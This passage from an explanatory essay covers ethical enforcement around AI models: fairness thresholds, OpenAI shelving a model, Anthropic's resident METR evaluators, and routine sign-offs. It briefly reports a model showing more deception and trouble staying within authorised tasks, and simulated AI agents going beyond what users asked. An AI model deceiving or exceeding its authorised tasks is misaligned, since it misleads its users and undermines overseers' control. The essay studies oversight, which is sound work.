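The threshold has to account for small samples. If the test data include 400 older borrowers who repaid, the standard error of their 15 per cent refusal rate, a measure of how far chance might move it, is about 1.8 percentage points. With only 50 such borrowers, it is about 5 points, and a six-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the rule doesn't set a minimum sample size, a fair model may fail by chance, or a team may claim that it has too little data to show anything.

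### A shelved model and resident evaluators

OpenAI planned to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

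This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop an expensive product at a highly competitive company. It is weaker evidence about individual practitioners, because the public account doesn't show whether an engineer had to argue for the decision or whether the test results were enough. OpenAI's leaders may also have feared the embarrassment of releasing a deceptive model.

OpenAI could have overruled the result, since it wrote the standard. Under the safety framework it published in April 2025, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A practitioner there can appeal to the company's own standard, which is a much better argument than "I think this is wrong", but the people she has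 to persuade can change that standard.

Anthropic has given outsiders a different kind of power. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

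Anthropic compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Although the six have similar access, the comparison overstates their authority. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to make changes. METR's evaluators can publish what they find, but Anthropic still decides whether to release a model and could presumably end the arrangement, which is voluntary. Their power is closer to a whistleblower's, except that they can use it without breaking a rule or risking a job at Anthropic.

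If an engineer at Anthropic raises a problem and a manager dismisses it, an evaluator with similar access may find the same problem and publish it. A manager who knows this has more to lose by ignoring her.

The Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could overrule that decision, though officials could still be wrong or under political pressure.

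### When sign-offs become routine

A required approval can turn into a habit. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an AI agent's work. In most cases where an agent went beyond what its user had asked for, a human had explicitly approved the action. Salerno and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly click "approve" may be tired rather than in favour.

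A bank reviewer who has 240 models to review each year, with impatient managers waiting, is in a similar position. Her signature would show only that she had received the form.

The same experiment offers some support for checking individual cases. Another group of participants wrote general policies in advance for what the agent could do, and these policies blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Review by a tired person may therefore still be better than a badly written rule. The bank could require signatures only for decisions that are hard to reverse and have reviewers record what they checked. It could also occasionally include a model with a known fault, since a reviewer who has refused nothing in three years may have seen only excellent models or may not be checking them properly.

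### Somebody still has to notice

Petitions, disclosures and written answers all begin with a person who has seen a problem. A threshold also depends on a person, because somebody has to think of checking age before the bank can calculate refusal rates by age automatically. If the bank tests only for gaps by sex and ethnicity, the loan model will pass despite its gap by age.

In the invented example from the start, 32 of 1,000 problems ended in a lasting fix. Suppose the bank introduces thresholds that catch 300 of the 1,000, the head of lending gets an exception for half of those, and teams build and keep the fix in 80 per cent of the rest. That produces 120 fixes. The other 700 problems go through the old chain and produce about 22 more, for a total of 142. If practitioners then noticed all 700, the total would rise to 176.

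In this example, the thresholds add 110 fixes and perfect noticing adds another 34. Noticing would account for a larger share of the added fixes if the tests covered less, as they probably would for a new kind of product whose faults nobody has catalogued.

Whether practitioners notice an ethical problem also depends on what their company lets them see. The DeepMind employees who hadn't heard about the Pentagon contract may have been as ethically sensitive as anyone who signed the letter. Their colleague told Nolan that people there now had to wonder whether the military would use their systems in ways they couldn't see or verify. A course in ethical sensitivity can't help much with that, but a rule requiring companies to tell staff where their work is going might help.
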